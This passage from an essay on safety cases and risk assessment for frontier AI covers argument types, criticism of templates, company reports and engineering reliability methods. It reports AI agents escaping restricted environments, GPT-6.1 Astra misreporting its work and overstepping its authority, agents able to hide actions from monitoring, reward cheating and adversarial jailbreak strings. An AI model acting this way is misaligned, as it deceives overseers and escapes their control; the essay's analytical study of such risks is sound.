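SMIRK's designers had to deal with only two kinds of hazard because the system performs one task. The developer of a general-purpose model can't list every hazard. Two papers from 2024 proposed safety cases for frontier models and kept the task manageable by covering only catastrophes. *Safety Cases: How to Justify the Safety of Advanced AI Systems* (Joshua Clymer and colleagues) defines a catastrophe as thousands of deaths or billions of dollars in damage. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (Buhl, Sett and colleagues) gives tens of thousands of deaths as an example. Both papers therefore leave out smaller harms, such as one patient dying after following a model's advice.

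### Three ways to argue that a model is safe

In an inability argument, developers claim that the model is too weak to cause a catastrophe, even if someone tries to use it for that purpose. To support this claim, they test the model for dangerous skills, such as planning a cyberattack, and the model must fail these tests.

In a safeguards argument, the developer accepts that the model has dangerous skills but claims that measures such as monitoring and limits on who may use it will prevent a catastrophe.

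A trust argument claims that the model will not cause a catastrophe even though it could. The evidence is the model's behaviour and training. This is probably the hardest claim to support, because good behaviour in a test is weaker evidence if the model can recognise tests. Clymer and colleagues add one more argument for when systems are much more powerful and developers might have to rely on AI advisers that have already proved credible.

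Buhl and colleagues expected developers to begin with inability arguments, which claim that a model lacks the skills to cause a catastrophe. They sketch a case for an imaginary trillion-parameter model that anyone with a free account can use. The objective is to keep the chance that the model causes an event with 1,000 or more deaths below one in 10 million per year. Experts choose "red lines", levels of dangerous skill that the model must not reach, and the developer tests whether it has reached any. Users will find better prompts and tools after release, so the developer leaves a margin for a year of such improvements and for some further training. The developer has to write a new case once improvements have used up the margin.

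That objective is far stricter than the evidence could support. Suppose assessors are 99 percent confident that a model below the red lines cannot cause such an event, and put the chance of one at 1 in 1,000 per year if they are wrong. The risk is then 0.01 × 0.001, or 1 in 100,000 per year, a hundred times the limit. To meet the limit, they would need 99.99 percent confidence in red lines that experts had chosen by judgement. Buhl and colleagues offer the sketch only as an illustration and don't claim that such a case would be sound, even for near-future models.

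They also distinguish a safety case from a safety framework, which is a company's general policy for managing the risks of its models. By the time of their paper, four companies had published frameworks and 16 had promised to. A framework might require extra security for any model that reaches a certain level of skill. A safety case also has to explain why models below that level are safe enough, because a company can follow its policy and still have set the threshold in the wrong place.

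### The cyber template, premise by premise

*Safety case template for frontier AI* (2024), by researchers at the Centre for the Governance of AI and the UK government's AI Security Institute, works out one inability argument in more detail, for cyberattacks. The argument is that a model able to help cause serious damage would succeed at certain test tasks, and the model in question fails them, so it lacks that ability. This conclusion depends on four premises.

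| Premise | Possible support | How it could be false |
|---|---|---|
| The developer has identified every serious way in which the model could help an attacker | Advice from security experts | Attackers find a way that nobody listed |
| A model that could help in one of those ways could also do the test tasks | A comparison of each task with a step in a real attack | The tasks are harder than the real steps, or different from them |
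| The tests bring out the model's full ability | Good tools, careful prompts and plenty of time | Somebody with better tools gets more out of the same model |
| The model fails the tasks | Test results | The model is good enough to pass |

The second premise is easy to get wrong. Suppose an attack on a hospital requires finding an unknown flaw in its software, writing a program to exploit the flaw, and avoiding detection. A developer might test a model on a task that combines all three steps. A model that failed the test could still be very useful to an experienced criminal who needed help only with finding the flaw.

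Feakins and colleagues, of the University of York, criticise how the template supports its claim that the system poses no risk of a novel cyberattack. The template places test evidence directly beneath the claim, with no argument for why that evidence is enough. Bloomfield and Rushby describe this gap as one between "something measured" and "something useful". Writing the missing argument might close the gap, but no similar fix can repair the fourth premise once a model becomes able to pass the tests.

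In an inability argument, the developer has to show that a model lacks a dangerous capability, so a developer who can't rule the capability out can't make the argument. OpenAI reached that point in 2026 with Astra. Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026) reports that on 7 August the company determined that the model might have critical cybersecurity capabilities, a threshold in its safety framework. OpenAI therefore applied its strictest security rules to all work involving Astra.

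More direct evidence also came from OpenAI, which had teams of AI agents try to break out of its restricted research environments. *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (The Straits Times, 2026) reports that the agents found previously unknown flaws, including one in Brotli, a widely used data compression program, that could have let attackers run their own code on other people's systems. Brotli's source code had contained a fix since February, but nobody had recognised the flaw as a security problem and no corrected version was available. Finding an exploitable flaw in widely used software is close to the real harm that the template's test tasks stand in for.

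The developer therefore has to argue from safeguards or trust instead of inability, although none of this proves that releasing Astra would lead to a catastrophe. Better tests can't make the inability argument work, because they reveal more of what the model can do. The template could still work for weaker models, or for harms that even the strongest models cannot yet cause.

### The criticism from York

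Clymer's and Buhl's groups both justify safety cases for AI by pointing to industries that already use them. Feakins and colleagues at York argue that those industries' experience no longer supports the proposal if AI researchers borrow the name but not the method.

Critics mainly object that safety cases for frontier models start too late. Engineers make an aircraft engine safe through decisions taken throughout its development, and passing tests, such as having birds fired into it, would not be enough to justify using it. Safety cases for frontier models mostly start with a finished model and argue that its developer may release it because testers found nothing dangerous. They contain little about earlier choices, such as whether to remove material about weapons from the training data, or whether to adopt a new design whose reasoning people might not be able to follow.

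Feakins and colleagues also think these cases neglect hazard analysis. One well-known hazard is that training can give a model a goal its developers did not intend. They ask whether this counts only once it could cause billions of dollars in damage, or only if the model is also superintelligent and scheming, and who decides. A case limited to catastrophes would omit the psychological harm a model could do by telling people what they want to hear.

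Feakins and colleagues also question some proposals about the method itself. One would turn safety arguments into fixed standards, although safety cases belong to a goal-setting system that is meant to stay flexible. Another would write a separate case for pretraining, the long first phase in which a model learns from huge amounts of data. This separation would hide how decisions made in pretraining affect later phases. Researchers at the AI Security Institute implied that arguments from a company's safety culture suit only weak systems, but Feakins and colleagues suggest the opposite, because a sound organisation matters more as the danger grows.

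The complaint about hazards is convincing. The complaint about timing is partly a matter of emphasis, because Buhl and colleagues do say that developers can write a safety case before building a system and use it to decide whether to begin training. The engine comparison also works only if designers know which decisions make a product safe. Engine makers know this from decades of theory, tests and accidents. But nobody knows how much removing a given set of documents reduces a model's knowledge of weapons until someone tests the trained model. Tests of the finished product will therefore matter more for AI than for engines, even in a safety case that covers all of development.

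Researchers have little good evidence that safety cases reduce accidents in any industry. This weakens the appeal to other industries made by both Feakins and colleagues and the people they criticise, because copying the method faithfully would not guarantee fewer accidents.

### Starting from hazards

Feakins and colleagues propose that developers build the safety case from a risk assessment. For each dangerous event, developers try to eliminate the hazard. If they can't, they reduce its likelihood or severity, record the remaining risk, and have a named "risk owner" decide whether to accept it. Their example is a model that could help someone make chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons.

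1. The model has this ability because its training data included relevant information. The data are too extensive for developers to remove all of it.
2. Developers train the model on people's ratings of its answers, which teaches it to refuse dangerous requests. Some users still get round the refusals.
3. Developers also train it to reason about written safety rules before it answers, to catch some of the requests that get through.
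4. The risk owner decides whether to accept what remains. That includes a side effect of step 2, because training on people's ratings can make a model flatter its users.

Step 4 applies the lesson from SMIRK and the Cruise taxi that a precaution can create a new hazard. Developers would also keep a hazard log, a running list of dangers and who is dealing with each.

The safety case then presents the results as a tree in Goal Structuring Notation. The top goal is that the system does not lead to a catastrophe. One branch covers weapons and another covers deceptive alignment, in which a model appears to share its developers' aims while pursuing others. Each branch includes controls during development, at deployment and afterwards. This is clearly better than arguing from test scores alone, but it is still a template, because the evidence comes from published research on each technique rather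 than measurements of a particular model. The weapons example also does not quantify the remaining risk.

Feakins and colleagues also struggle to assess the risk of extinction, because if extinction counts as infinitely bad, even a tiny chance of it makes the risk infinite. They suggest the British principle that a company should reduce a risk until further reductions would cost grossly more than they are worth. But no finite cost is excessive compared with an infinite harm, so somebody still has to put a finite value on the harm or set a limit on its probability.

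A related York proposal, Habli and colleagues' BIG argument, covers both single-purpose and general-purpose systems. BIG stands for balanced, integrated and grounded. A balanced case considers safety alongside other ethical concerns, such as privacy and fairness. An integrated case joins the social, ethical and technical reasoning in one argument that a reviewer can trace. A grounded case follows established safety practice, which includes considering where people will use the system.

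If a hospital wanted a general-purpose model to summarise patients' notes, its BIG argument would cover the effects on patients and staff, the hospital's whole record system, and the model's errors within that system. The hospital knows its environment, so it can list hazards such as a summary that omits an allergy. This fits Bloomfield and Rushby's advice that application developers should do the early steps of safety engineering. That advice helps less with cyberattacks, because an attacker who uses the model will not write a safety case, so the model's developer has to address that danger before releasing the model to everyone.

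### Greenblatt's objections

Ryan Greenblatt, a researcher at the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, doubts that developers should aim for safety cases. He argued in 2025 that if AI becomes very powerful within a few years, AI companies are unlikely to produce high-assurance cases, which establish a very low risk of catastrophe. He thought the science would not be ready in time and the companies would be unlikely to stop and wait for it.

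In another essay from that year, *Focus transparency on risk reports, not safety cases*, he objected, much as Leveson did, that having to conclude a system is safe distorts the writers' judgement. He would prefer companies to publish what they know about the risks, favourable or not, without having to reach that conclusion.

Feakins and colleagues reply that safety engineers have long debated this danger, under names such as "paper safety", and that a proper safety case gathers evidence about risk throughout development. That is a fair account of how people should write a safety case, but the Nimrod's was not written that way.

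A better reply is that somebody still has to decide whether to release the model after a risk report is written, and if they don't write down why the evidence is good enough, outsiders can't find mistakes in their reasoning. The two kinds of document could also be closer than Greenblatt's title suggests. A risk report that states a conclusion and argues for it is much like a safety case whose authors are free to conclude that the system is not safe.

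The researcher Ajeya Cotra (2026) is also sceptical, writing in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* that companies do not make structured claims about risk that outsiders could cleanly verify or falsify. Nobody has a settled method for measuring whether a powerful system might try to undermine human control. Companies do report scores on tests of alignment, meaning how well a model follows its developers' intentions, but it is hard to tell whether training has just taught the models to do well on those tests. She worries that talk of auditing has got ahead of the science. Her point is a reason to publish the underlying evidence, whatever companies call the document.

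Events in 2026 support Greenblatt's doubts about time. The Nimrod's safety case took years and was still poor, whereas OpenAI had a candidate successor to GPT-6 Astra within a month of Astra's release. According to The News International's *OpenAI safety leader who led 12 launch reports quits*, David Robinson, who wrote the safety reports for 12 OpenAI launches, resigned and argued in *The Atlantic* that the rush between launches left too little room for care. He wants AI companies to have redundant safeguards like those of nuclear plants and busy airports. OpenAI responds that it keeps strengthening its safety practices.

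But companies can choose to go more slowly. Help Net Security reports that OpenAI paused some training for two weeks in August and delayed its largest planned run until it had more evidence of alignment. It paused training of its most capable models again in September and resumed on 1 October. These pauses lasted weeks, but a safety case of the kind aviation regulators expect would probably take much longer.

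On 30 November OpenAI proposed industry-wide limits on how far AI may surpass human abilities, under which developers would have to demonstrate adequate safeguards before building anything more powerful. Anews' *OpenAI proposes limits on superintelligence to preserve human control* (2026) reports that the company cited the competitive disadvantage from its September pause as a reason for common standards. If its rivals agreed to the limits, Greenblatt's assumption that companies will not wait would be much less plausible.

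The proposed limits would partly rely on perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts the next piece of text. A model with a perplexity of 10 is about as uncertain as if it were choosing among 10 equally likely pieces. Developers would agree how reliably they must be able to monitor a model before going past a given level. Perplexity is easy to measure, but reinforcement learning can make a model much better at attacking computers without making it better at predicting text. OpenAI would use perplexity alongside other evaluations, which would have to detect such gains.

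### What the companies have written

Anthropic has moved in the direction that Greenblatt recommends. In October 2025 it published a pilot report on the risk that its model Claude Opus 4 would sabotage people's work in ways that could later contribute to a catastrophe. Anthropic was moderately confident both that the model had no consistent dangerous goals and that it could not carry out complex sabotage undetected. It concluded that the risk was very low but not negligible. The report combines a trust argument with an inability argument, and the inability argument will weaken as models improve. In February 2026 Anthropic rewrote its safety framework, the Responsible Scaling Policy, and made Risk Reports a central part of it.

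OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published on 28 September 2026, calls for structured safety documentation before a developer continues any frontier reinforcement learning run. It describes full safety cases as an "aspirational north star" and says that matching the rigour of aviation or nuclear power will be hard because new complexity emerges at each level of AI ability.

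The guidelines apply only to reinforcement learning, not to internal or external deployment, according to The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer*. A developer could follow all of them and still have no argument that the public can use the model safely. They focus on this stage because a model may learn during it to earn rewards by cheating or by breaking out of its test environment, so harm can occur before anyone decides to release the model.

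Several of the measures aim to keep the evidence reliable. Developers would track whether models recognise tests, and would set thresholds for blocking a run. They would keep tamper-proof records of what agents do. Automated graders would not see the model's written reasoning, because a model penalised for writing down a plan to cheat may learn to cheat without writing it down.

Other measures concern people. In *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*, the blogger thezvi lists written dissents, in which staff imagine that the run has gone wrong and explain why. A run would also need approval from the research lead, the Head of Safety and the Chief Scientist, so each would have a veto. The dissents are a promising way to counter confirmation bias because they make somebody responsible for finding defeaters, but they will work only if managers sometimes act on them. The blogger would extend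 the vetoes to the board and technical staff, and would count an attempt to misbehave as an incident even if a safeguard blocked it. He doubts that the whole list would amount to a safety case for a sufficiently advanced system.

The guidelines also call for alerts that can pause a run automatically. This would fix a weakness in OpenAI's arrangements, which Help Net Security described in August. The company's monitoring checked activity as the model produced each piece of text and passed possible problems to automated investigators. This added an estimated 20 percent to the computing used by the activity it monitored. OpenAI aimed to raise an alert within 30 minutes of a concern surfacing. Staff then had to pause the activity unless they could establish within another 30 minutes that the alarm was false. An agent that can take many actions a minute might therefore keep working for an hour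 after the first sign of trouble.

### GPT-6.1 Astra

In the same week as the guidelines, OpenAI cancelled the release of GPT-6.1 Astra. Saachi Jain, the company's head of safety systems, said the model had done worse than its predecessor in two respects, according to a *Wall Street Journal* report quoted by thezvi. It was less honest with users about what it had and hadn't done, and it went beyond its authority by continuing with tasks without asking permission and sometimes using outside tools when that might be unsafe. OpenAI still hopes to build later models on the same base model by training it differently.

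The cancellation is good evidence that internal tests can stop a release, but weaker evidence that OpenAI would put safety before profit. Sam Altman, the company's chief executive, called it part of the normal course of business, since the model would not have been good for users. The evidence would be stronger if OpenAI cancelled a model that customers would love after it failed a test for a danger they would never notice.

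Jain's comparison was also with the previous model. A regression from GPT-6 Astra is a reason to investigate, but it doesn't show whether GPT-6 Astra was safe enough. If a company compares each model only with the one before, it can keep its models from getting less safe without ever stating what level of safety is acceptable. A safety case has to state that level in its main claim, preferably before the results arrive.

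OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026), dated 18 November, describes safety cases as a process that the company has already introduced. A model needs a safety review before it moves from research to use by employees, and from there to outside customers. During research, when OpenAI is least sure how a model will behave, it relies mainly on monitoring and on isolating the model from the internet. As the model gets more access, its alignment and the controls in the surrounding system matter more. The process goes beyond the September guidelines by covering deployment, but it is less definite about who can stop a model. OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group "may" review the decisions, whereas the guidelines require three named leaders to approve a run.

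### Whether any of these is a safety case

Buhl and colleagues use the usual definition of a safety case. They stress that its objective, or main claim, must be about an outcome, such as an acceptably low risk, and not the process developers followed.

Researchers' safety case templates contain objectives and arguments but don't cover a real system. OpenAI's September guidelines and November account describe how real models are trained, tested and approved, but describing this process does not establish that any particular model is safe enough. If OpenAI's internal safety cases argue that a model is safe enough, outsiders need to see the argument before they can look for defeaters.

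Anthropic's pilot report comes closest to a safety case for a general-purpose model, because it states a conclusion about the risk from a named model, Claude Opus 4, and gives reasons for it. The report covers only sabotage by the model, so it could be at most one part of a case for release. It concludes that the risk is "very low", but it would need to define that term before a reviewer could judge whether the evidence is sufficient.

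More precise claims may come from outside. thezvi, in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, reports that Apollo Research, one of four independent assessors that OpenAI engaged in November to complement its safety cases, will examine four claims about the company's models:

- Training did not reward them for subversion, meaning covert work against their developers' intentions.
- Strong tests do not provoke it.
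- The models have not attempted it during use inside the company.
- Their reasoning would reveal it.

Evidence could show any of these claims to be false, which makes them more useful to a reviewer than a general assurance that the company manages risk carefully. The claim about use inside the company already has one defeater. In a pilot review earlier in 2026, METR and Redwood Research, two organisations that assess AI risks, found a flaw that agents could have used to keep hundreds of their actions from being monitored. OpenAI told them that it had since fixed every weakness affecting its production safeguards, but they had not verified the fixes. If agents could have hidden that many actions, a clean record from before the fix is weak evidence that they attempted nothing.

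## Calculating risk and building in margin

Anthropic called the risk of sabotage by Claude Opus 4 "very low" but did not give a number. Engineers in older fields usually do. Structural engineers calculate how likely a beam is to fail, and nuclear engineers calculate the risk from a whole plant using the failure rates of its parts. Both calculations need measurements that AI developers mostly lack, so some researchers have begun to use experts' estimates instead.

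### Load and resistance

A beam fails when the load on it exceeds its resistance, which is the greatest load it can bear. Engineers know neither figure exactly, because steel varies from batch to batch and nobody can be sure how heavy a bridge's traffic will get in the next fifty years. Engineers therefore give each quantity a mean and a standard deviation, which measures its spread.

Suppose a beam's resistance has a mean of 150 and a standard deviation of 15, and its load has a mean of 100 and a standard deviation of 10. The margin is the resistance minus the load, so its mean is 50. If the two vary independently, the margin's standard deviation is √(15² + 10²), or about 18. The reliability index, β, is the number of standard deviations between the mean margin and zero:

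β = (150 − 100) / √(15² + 10²) ≈ 2.8

If both quantities follow a normal distribution, the load exceeds the resistance about 0.3 percent of the time. This beam falls well short of the target for ordinary buildings in the Eurocodes, Europe's standards for structures, which is an index of 3.8 over 50 years, or a failure probability of about 1 in 14,000.

The engineers could use a stronger beam, whose mean resistance would have to be about 169 if the spreads stayed the same. They could also reduce the uncertainty through better quality control. If this halved the standard deviation of the resistance to 7.5, the index would be 4.0 and the failure probability about 1 in 32,000. That is almost ninety times lower than before, although the mean resistance is still one and a half times the mean load. Engineers can therefore tell little from the size of a margin until they have measured the spread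 of both the load and the resistance.

Designers seldom calculate the index themselves. Under the Eurocodes, they multiply the expected loads by safety factors, typically 1.35 for the structure's own weight and for road traffic on bridges, and 1.5 for occupants or wind. They also reduce the assumed strength of the materials. Code writers chose these factors so that ordinary designs would roughly meet the target. The resulting probabilities leave out gross mistakes, such as the failure to recalculate the Quebec Bridge's weight, so they are better for comparing designs than for predicting how many buildings will collapse.

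### What a margin could mean for a model

Robustness to input changes looks like a natural equivalent. The load would be the size of the change, and the resistance would be the largest change that doesn't alter the network's answer. Randomised smoothing gives a figure for the resistance, such as the radius of 0.64 in the earlier example.

Suppose a camera adds random noise to a colour image of 224 by 224 pixels, which contains 150,528 values. If the noise in each value has a standard deviation of 1 percent of the brightness range, the total change is about 0.01 × √150,528, or 3.9. That is six times the radius, so by this measure every image overloads the network. In practice the noise may have little effect, because the radius allows for the most damaging change possible and random noise almost never resembles that change. But an attacker will search for it. Engineers can measure how often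 strong winds blow, and nobody aims the wind at a bridge's weakest joint, but they have no such statistics for what an attacker will try. An index could still be useful for sensor noise if engineers measured the network's resistance to that kind of noise.

Capability thresholds are the other candidate. A company can set a limit on a model's dangerous skills below the danger point, the level at which those skills could cause a catastrophe, as Buhl and colleagues did with their red lines. The model's ability is the load, and the danger point is the resistance. Suppose experts put the danger point at 150 on a test where the model scores 100. The gap is the same as the beam's, but the experts are guessing, so the standard deviation of the danger point might be 40. The choice of prompts and tools might give the score a standard deviation of 20. The reliability index is then 1.1, and the chance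 that the model is already dangerous is about 13 percent. If a year of better tools adds 20 points to the score, the chance rises to about 25 percent.

Even these invented figures make the method look better than it is, because they treat the errors in the score as random. Wisakanto, Rogero and colleagues (2025) point out in *Adapting Probabilistic Risk Assessment for AI* that tests can establish only a lower bound on what a model can do, so most of the error is in the dangerous direction. The danger point is even harder to measure. A laboratory can find a beam's resistance by loading samples until they break, but nobody can responsibly find a model's danger point that way.

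Thresholds set for each model separately also don't account for what several models could do together. Kasirzadeh (2024), in *Measurement Challenges in AI Catastrophic Risk Governance and Safety Frameworks*, raised this objection to the first version of Anthropic's scaling policy and criticised the lack of rigorous justification for its numerical thresholds. Anthropic has since rewritten the policy. Leaving a gap below the suspected danger point is still sensible, but no one can yet say how likely failure is with a given gap.

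### Fault trees and event trees

The reliability index describes one part that fails in one way. A nuclear plant has thousands of parts, and a serious accident usually requires several failures. Probabilistic risk assessment calculates the frequency of accidents from the failure probabilities of parts and safeguards, using two kinds of diagram. An event tree starts with something going wrong and branches at each safeguard according to whether it works. A fault tree starts with a failure, such as the loss of backup power, and traces it back to the combinations of smaller failures that could cause it.

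Suppose a plant loses power from the grid once in 20 years. It has two backup generators, each of which fails to start one time in 20, and both supply power through the same switch, which fails 0.75 percent of the time. Backup power fails if both generators fail or if the switch fails. Ignoring the tiny chance that all three fail together, the probability is

(0.05 × 0.05) + 0.0075 = 0.01

The plant can still cool its core with a steam-driven pump, which fails one time in 50. The frequency of core damage from this sequence of events is therefore

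0.05 × 0.01 × 0.02 = 0.00001 per year

or once in 100,000 years of operation. The calculation also helps engineers decide what to improve. The switch causes three-quarters of the failures of backup power, so a third generator on the same switch would do little good. A full assessment adds up a great many such sequences. International guidance has set targets of no more than one case of core damage in 10,000 reactor-years for existing plants and one in 100,000 for new ones.

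### The Reactor Safety Study

*Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026) describes the Reactor Safety Study, or WASH-1400, as the first large-scale use of both diagrams. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission published the study in 1975. Norman Rasmussen, an engineer at MIT, and his team estimated the chance of a core meltdown at about 1 in 20,000 per reactor per year. Their executive summary compared the danger to the public from a hundred reactors with the danger from meteorites.

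Critics thought the study made too little allowance for human error and for single causes that disable several safeguards. In 1978 a review group appointed by the Commission and led by the physicist Harold Lewis endorsed the method but found that Rasmussen's team had greatly understated the uncertainty in their results. The group could not tell whether the estimated risk was too high or too low. The Commission withdrew its support for the executive summary in January 1979. The Three Mile Island accident happened two months later and involved a stuck valve, a slow loss of cooling water and mistakes by the operators. It damaged the nuclear industry's reputation but improved the method's, because the study had already identified small leaks and human error as important sources of risk.

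The accidents at Three Mile Island, Chernobyl and Fukushima melted or destroyed the cores of five power reactors. The world's reactors have run for roughly 20,000 reactor-years. That is about one such loss per 4,000 reactor-years, a rate several times the study's estimate. The comparison is crude because the study examined only American plants, Chernobyl's design was very different, and three of the five losses had the same cause. But nuclear engineers at least have a record to check their calculations against.

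### How much risk is tolerable

A calculated frequency doesn't settle whether people should accept the risk. Chauncey Starr, a nuclear engineer who helped found the field, proposed an upper limit for nuclear power of 100 deaths a year per million people, which he considered comparable to the risks of routine living. *Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security* (Khlaaf and Myers West, 2025) describes his work and his distinction between individual risk, which is one person's annual chance of being killed, and societal risk, which is the chance of an event that kills many people. If a dam has a one in a million chance each year of bursting and drowning a town of 100,000, each resident's risk is tiny, but a government may still find the risk of losing the whole town unacceptable.

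British law requires employers to reduce risks as far as is reasonably practicable, which engineers express as keeping risk "as low as reasonably practicable" (ALARP). In a 1949 case about a death in a coal mine, the Court of Appeal held that an employer could refuse a precaution only if its cost was grossly disproportionate to the reduction in risk. The safety regulator's *Reducing Risks, Protecting People* (2001) added rough limits. It treats a yearly risk of death above 1 in 1,000 for workers, or 1 in 10,000 for the public, as normally unacceptable, and a risk below 1 in a million as broadly acceptable. A risk between those levels is tolerable only if it is ALARP.

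Suppose 100 people each face a yearly risk of death of 1 in 10,000, and a new safeguard would halve it. The safeguard would prevent 0.005 deaths a year, worth £10,000 if society values preventing a death at £2 million. A company would normally have to install it even if it cost £15,000 a year, but could probably refuse if it cost £500,000. The courts have never fixed the exact ratio of cost to benefit at which a company may refuse.

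The rule is harder to apply when nobody can estimate how much a precaution reduces the risk, as is usual with AI. Tolerable levels of risk also differ between technologies. Bloomfield and Rushby report a judgement that people find a death caused by an autonomous vehicle a hundred times less tolerable than one caused by a human driver. They add that minor risks can become intolerable when AI repeats them on a vast scale.

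### Three safeguards and one flood

Defence in depth means putting several safeguards in series, so that harm requires all of them to fail. If three safeguards each fail once in 100 demands, and they fail independently, all three fail together once in a million:

0.01 × 0.01 × 0.01 = 0.000001

An engineer should be suspicious of this result. Industrial standards sort safeguards into four safety integrity levels, and Khlaaf and Myers West give the range for the strictest as one failure in 10,000 to 100,000 demands. Multiplying the failure probabilities makes three mediocre safeguards together appear ten times more reliable than the best that level covers.

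Now suppose that 5 percent of each safeguard's failures come from one cause that defeats all three at once. This common-cause failure happens with probability

0.05 × 0.01 = 0.0005

or once in 2,000 demands, which is about 500 times as often as the first calculation suggested. A fourth safeguard with the same weakness would make almost no difference. Reducing the shared portion from 5 to 1 percent would make joint failure about five times rarer.

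The Fukushima Daiichi plant in Japan had 13 emergency generators for its six reactors. On 11 March 2011 an earthquake cut the plant off from the grid. The running reactors shut down, and the generators started as designed. Less than an hour later, a tsunami about 14 metres high flooded the site, where the ground around the first four reactors was 10 metres above sea level. Most of the generators were in basements. Three air-cooled ones stood higher up and stayed dry, but the water ruined the switchgear that carried power from two of them. The third kept working and helped to save reactors 5 and 6, but reactors 1, 2 and 3 melted down.

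Engineers choose a "design basis" for such hazards, which is the worst event the plant must withstand. Bloomfield and Rushby give the largest credible tsunami as an example. Fukushima's operator had assumed a wave of less than 6 metres. In 2008 its staff calculated that a wave could reach 15.7 metres, but the company did not act on the result before the disaster. Multiplying the generators' individual failure rates would have made the backup system look excellent, because those rates do not account for a flood.

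### Safeguards with the same base model

AI developers can make a similar mistake if they build their safeguards from one base model, a general model that they adapt for particular jobs. Suppose a company trains a model to refuse dangerous requests, and uses a second version to screen what users ask and a third to screen the answers. Because all three learned from much the same text, a request in an unusual code or a rare language might get past all of them.

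Separately built models can share weaknesses. In 2023 Andy Zou and colleagues searched for strings of text that made open models comply with harmful requests, then tried them on commercial models. The strings worked up to 84 percent of the time against OpenAI's models, but only about 2 percent of the time against Anthropic's Claude 2. One of the open models had been trained on conversations with ChatGPT, which the researchers suggested might explain the high figure for OpenAI. These models are now old, but the experiment shows that the overlap between two models' weaknesses can be large or small, so a developer has to measure it.

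One way to test whether safeguards fail independently is to try the same 1,000 attacks on each. If each of three safeguards misses 100 attacks and their failures are independent, about one attack should get past all three. If 40 do, the safeguards share many of their weaknesses. The test can't establish how independent the safeguards will be in use, because real attackers will look for new methods and concentrate on any that defeat every layer.

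Safeguards that work in different ways are less likely to fail together. Cutting a model off from the internet, for example, does not depend on a monitoring model interpreting its output correctly. Bloomfield and Rushby found no mention of diversity or defence in depth in the AI safety frameworks they examined in 2024. The frameworks relied on adjusting the model itself, which Bloomfield and Rushby compared to a fox guarding a henhouse. OpenAI has since combined monitoring with isolation, though its agents have found flaws in both.

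### Accidents in which nothing breaks

Fault trees are good at finding combinations of broken parts, but less good at finding accidents like the loss of the Mars Polar Lander, where every part worked as specified. Leveson developed Systems-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA) for such accidents. It treats safety as a control problem and has four steps.

1. Analysts list the losses they want to prevent and the hazards that could lead to them.
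2. They draw the control structure, showing who or what gives commands, and what information comes back. It can include drivers, managers and regulators as well as software.
3. They ask how each command could be unsafe.
4. They look for reasons why a controller might act that way, such as a false picture of the situation.

The third step uses four standard categories. For the pedestrian brake, they might produce the following.

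| Kind of unsafe control | Example |
|---|---|
| A necessary command is missing | The software does not brake for someone outside a crosswalk |
| A command creates a hazard | It brakes hard for a drinks can with a lorry close behind |
| A command comes too early, too late or in the wrong order | It waits one second to guard against false alarms |
| A command ends too soon or lasts too long | It releases the brake when a pedestrian falls out of the camera's view |

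The first and third examples describe the car that killed a woman in Tempe. In the fourth step, analysts could have discovered that discarding her tracking history made the software misjudge where she was going, and that this could happen without any part of the car failing.

STPA does not produce probabilities. Leveson sees this as a strength because she considers most probabilities for software errors and human decisions unfounded. It is also a practical limitation, because analysts who find fifty unsafe commands still have to decide which to deal with first, and applying a rule like ALARP requires some idea of how much each precaution reduces risk.

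Mylius (2025), in *Systematic Hazard Analysis for Frontier AI using STPA*, applied STPA to a published safety case for controlling an AI agent and found that it can identify causes that a less structured analysis may miss. *Who Analyses the Analyser?* (2026) describes an STPA of a tool that uses a language model to help engineers find hazards. The controllers included the model, the software that checked its output and the engineer on call. The hazards included emailing a report while the checker's errors are unresolved, and attributing two results to different versions of the model without notifying anyone. The researchers derived 21 principles for the tool's analysis and 8 for the surrounding system, and linked each to the code that enforces it. This is careful engineering, but it does not show how many hazards the tool will still miss.

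### Probabilistic risk assessment for AI

A nuclear engineer can look up how often a type of pump fails. Wisakanto and colleagues explain that this approach doesn't work for a neural network, because it has no separate parts with known failure rates. A model can also cause harm in ways nobody anticipated. Wisakanto and colleagues propose an adapted method, in which assessors look for hazards under four headings: the model's capabilities, its specialist knowledge, its tools and access, and the parts of society it could affect. The assessors imagine each item at its highest plausible level, with everything else unchanged, and ask what harm would become possible.

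The assessors then trace the steps from the model to the harm and estimate likelihood and severity in broad bands, such as factors of ten. A workbook combines the bands into a report card. The probabilities come from the assessors' judgement, which they explain in writing, rather than from a record of failures. Wisakanto and colleagues deliberately favour breadth over precision and would accept "a mediocre answer to the right question". That seems reasonable for finding neglected dangers, but a band spanning a factor of ten is too wide to show that a small improvement has worked.

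Murray, Quarks and colleagues (2025), in *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*, attempted more exact figures. They modelled nine kinds of cyberattack, from amateur phishing to espionage by states, and calculated the expected yearly damage from each as

number of attackers × attempts per attacker × probability of success × damage per success

They first estimated these figures for a world without useful AI, using historical data and expert review. They then asked how each figure would change if attackers had a model that could solve particular tasks from two sets of hacking tests, Cybench and BountyBench. Finally, they drew thousands of random values from the estimated ranges and multiplied them to get a range for the total damage.

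Nine of the 43 cybersecurity experts the researchers invited provided the new estimates for ransomware attacks on small companies. Each expert had to provide 50 estimates, discuss them with the others and then revise them. This process took so long that the researchers used a language model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, for the other eight kinds of attack. They told it to answer as five different experts, and one human expert checked the results for implausible values.

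In the models, the AI of autumn 2025 increased the risk in seven of the nine cases and seemed to reduce it in the other two, espionage and ransomware attacks on large companies. The researchers attribute these reductions partly to the simulated experts' belief that AI tools would hinder skilled attackers. Another cause was that the simulated experts gave narrower ranges than the original estimates, which removed some of the very high values and lowered the average.

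The human and simulated experts both assessed the attack on small companies. The simulated experts' probabilities were within 6 percent of the humans' on average, but their estimates of quantities, such as the number of attackers, were up to 70 percent lower. The humans' estimate of the increase in total risk was in places more than ten times the simulated experts' estimate. Multiplying the four figures makes such gaps likely, because two groups that differ by a factor of two on each figure will differ by a factor of 16 in the result. Murray and colleagues therefore advise against using their exact numbers for decisions.

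### Whether experts' estimates are enough

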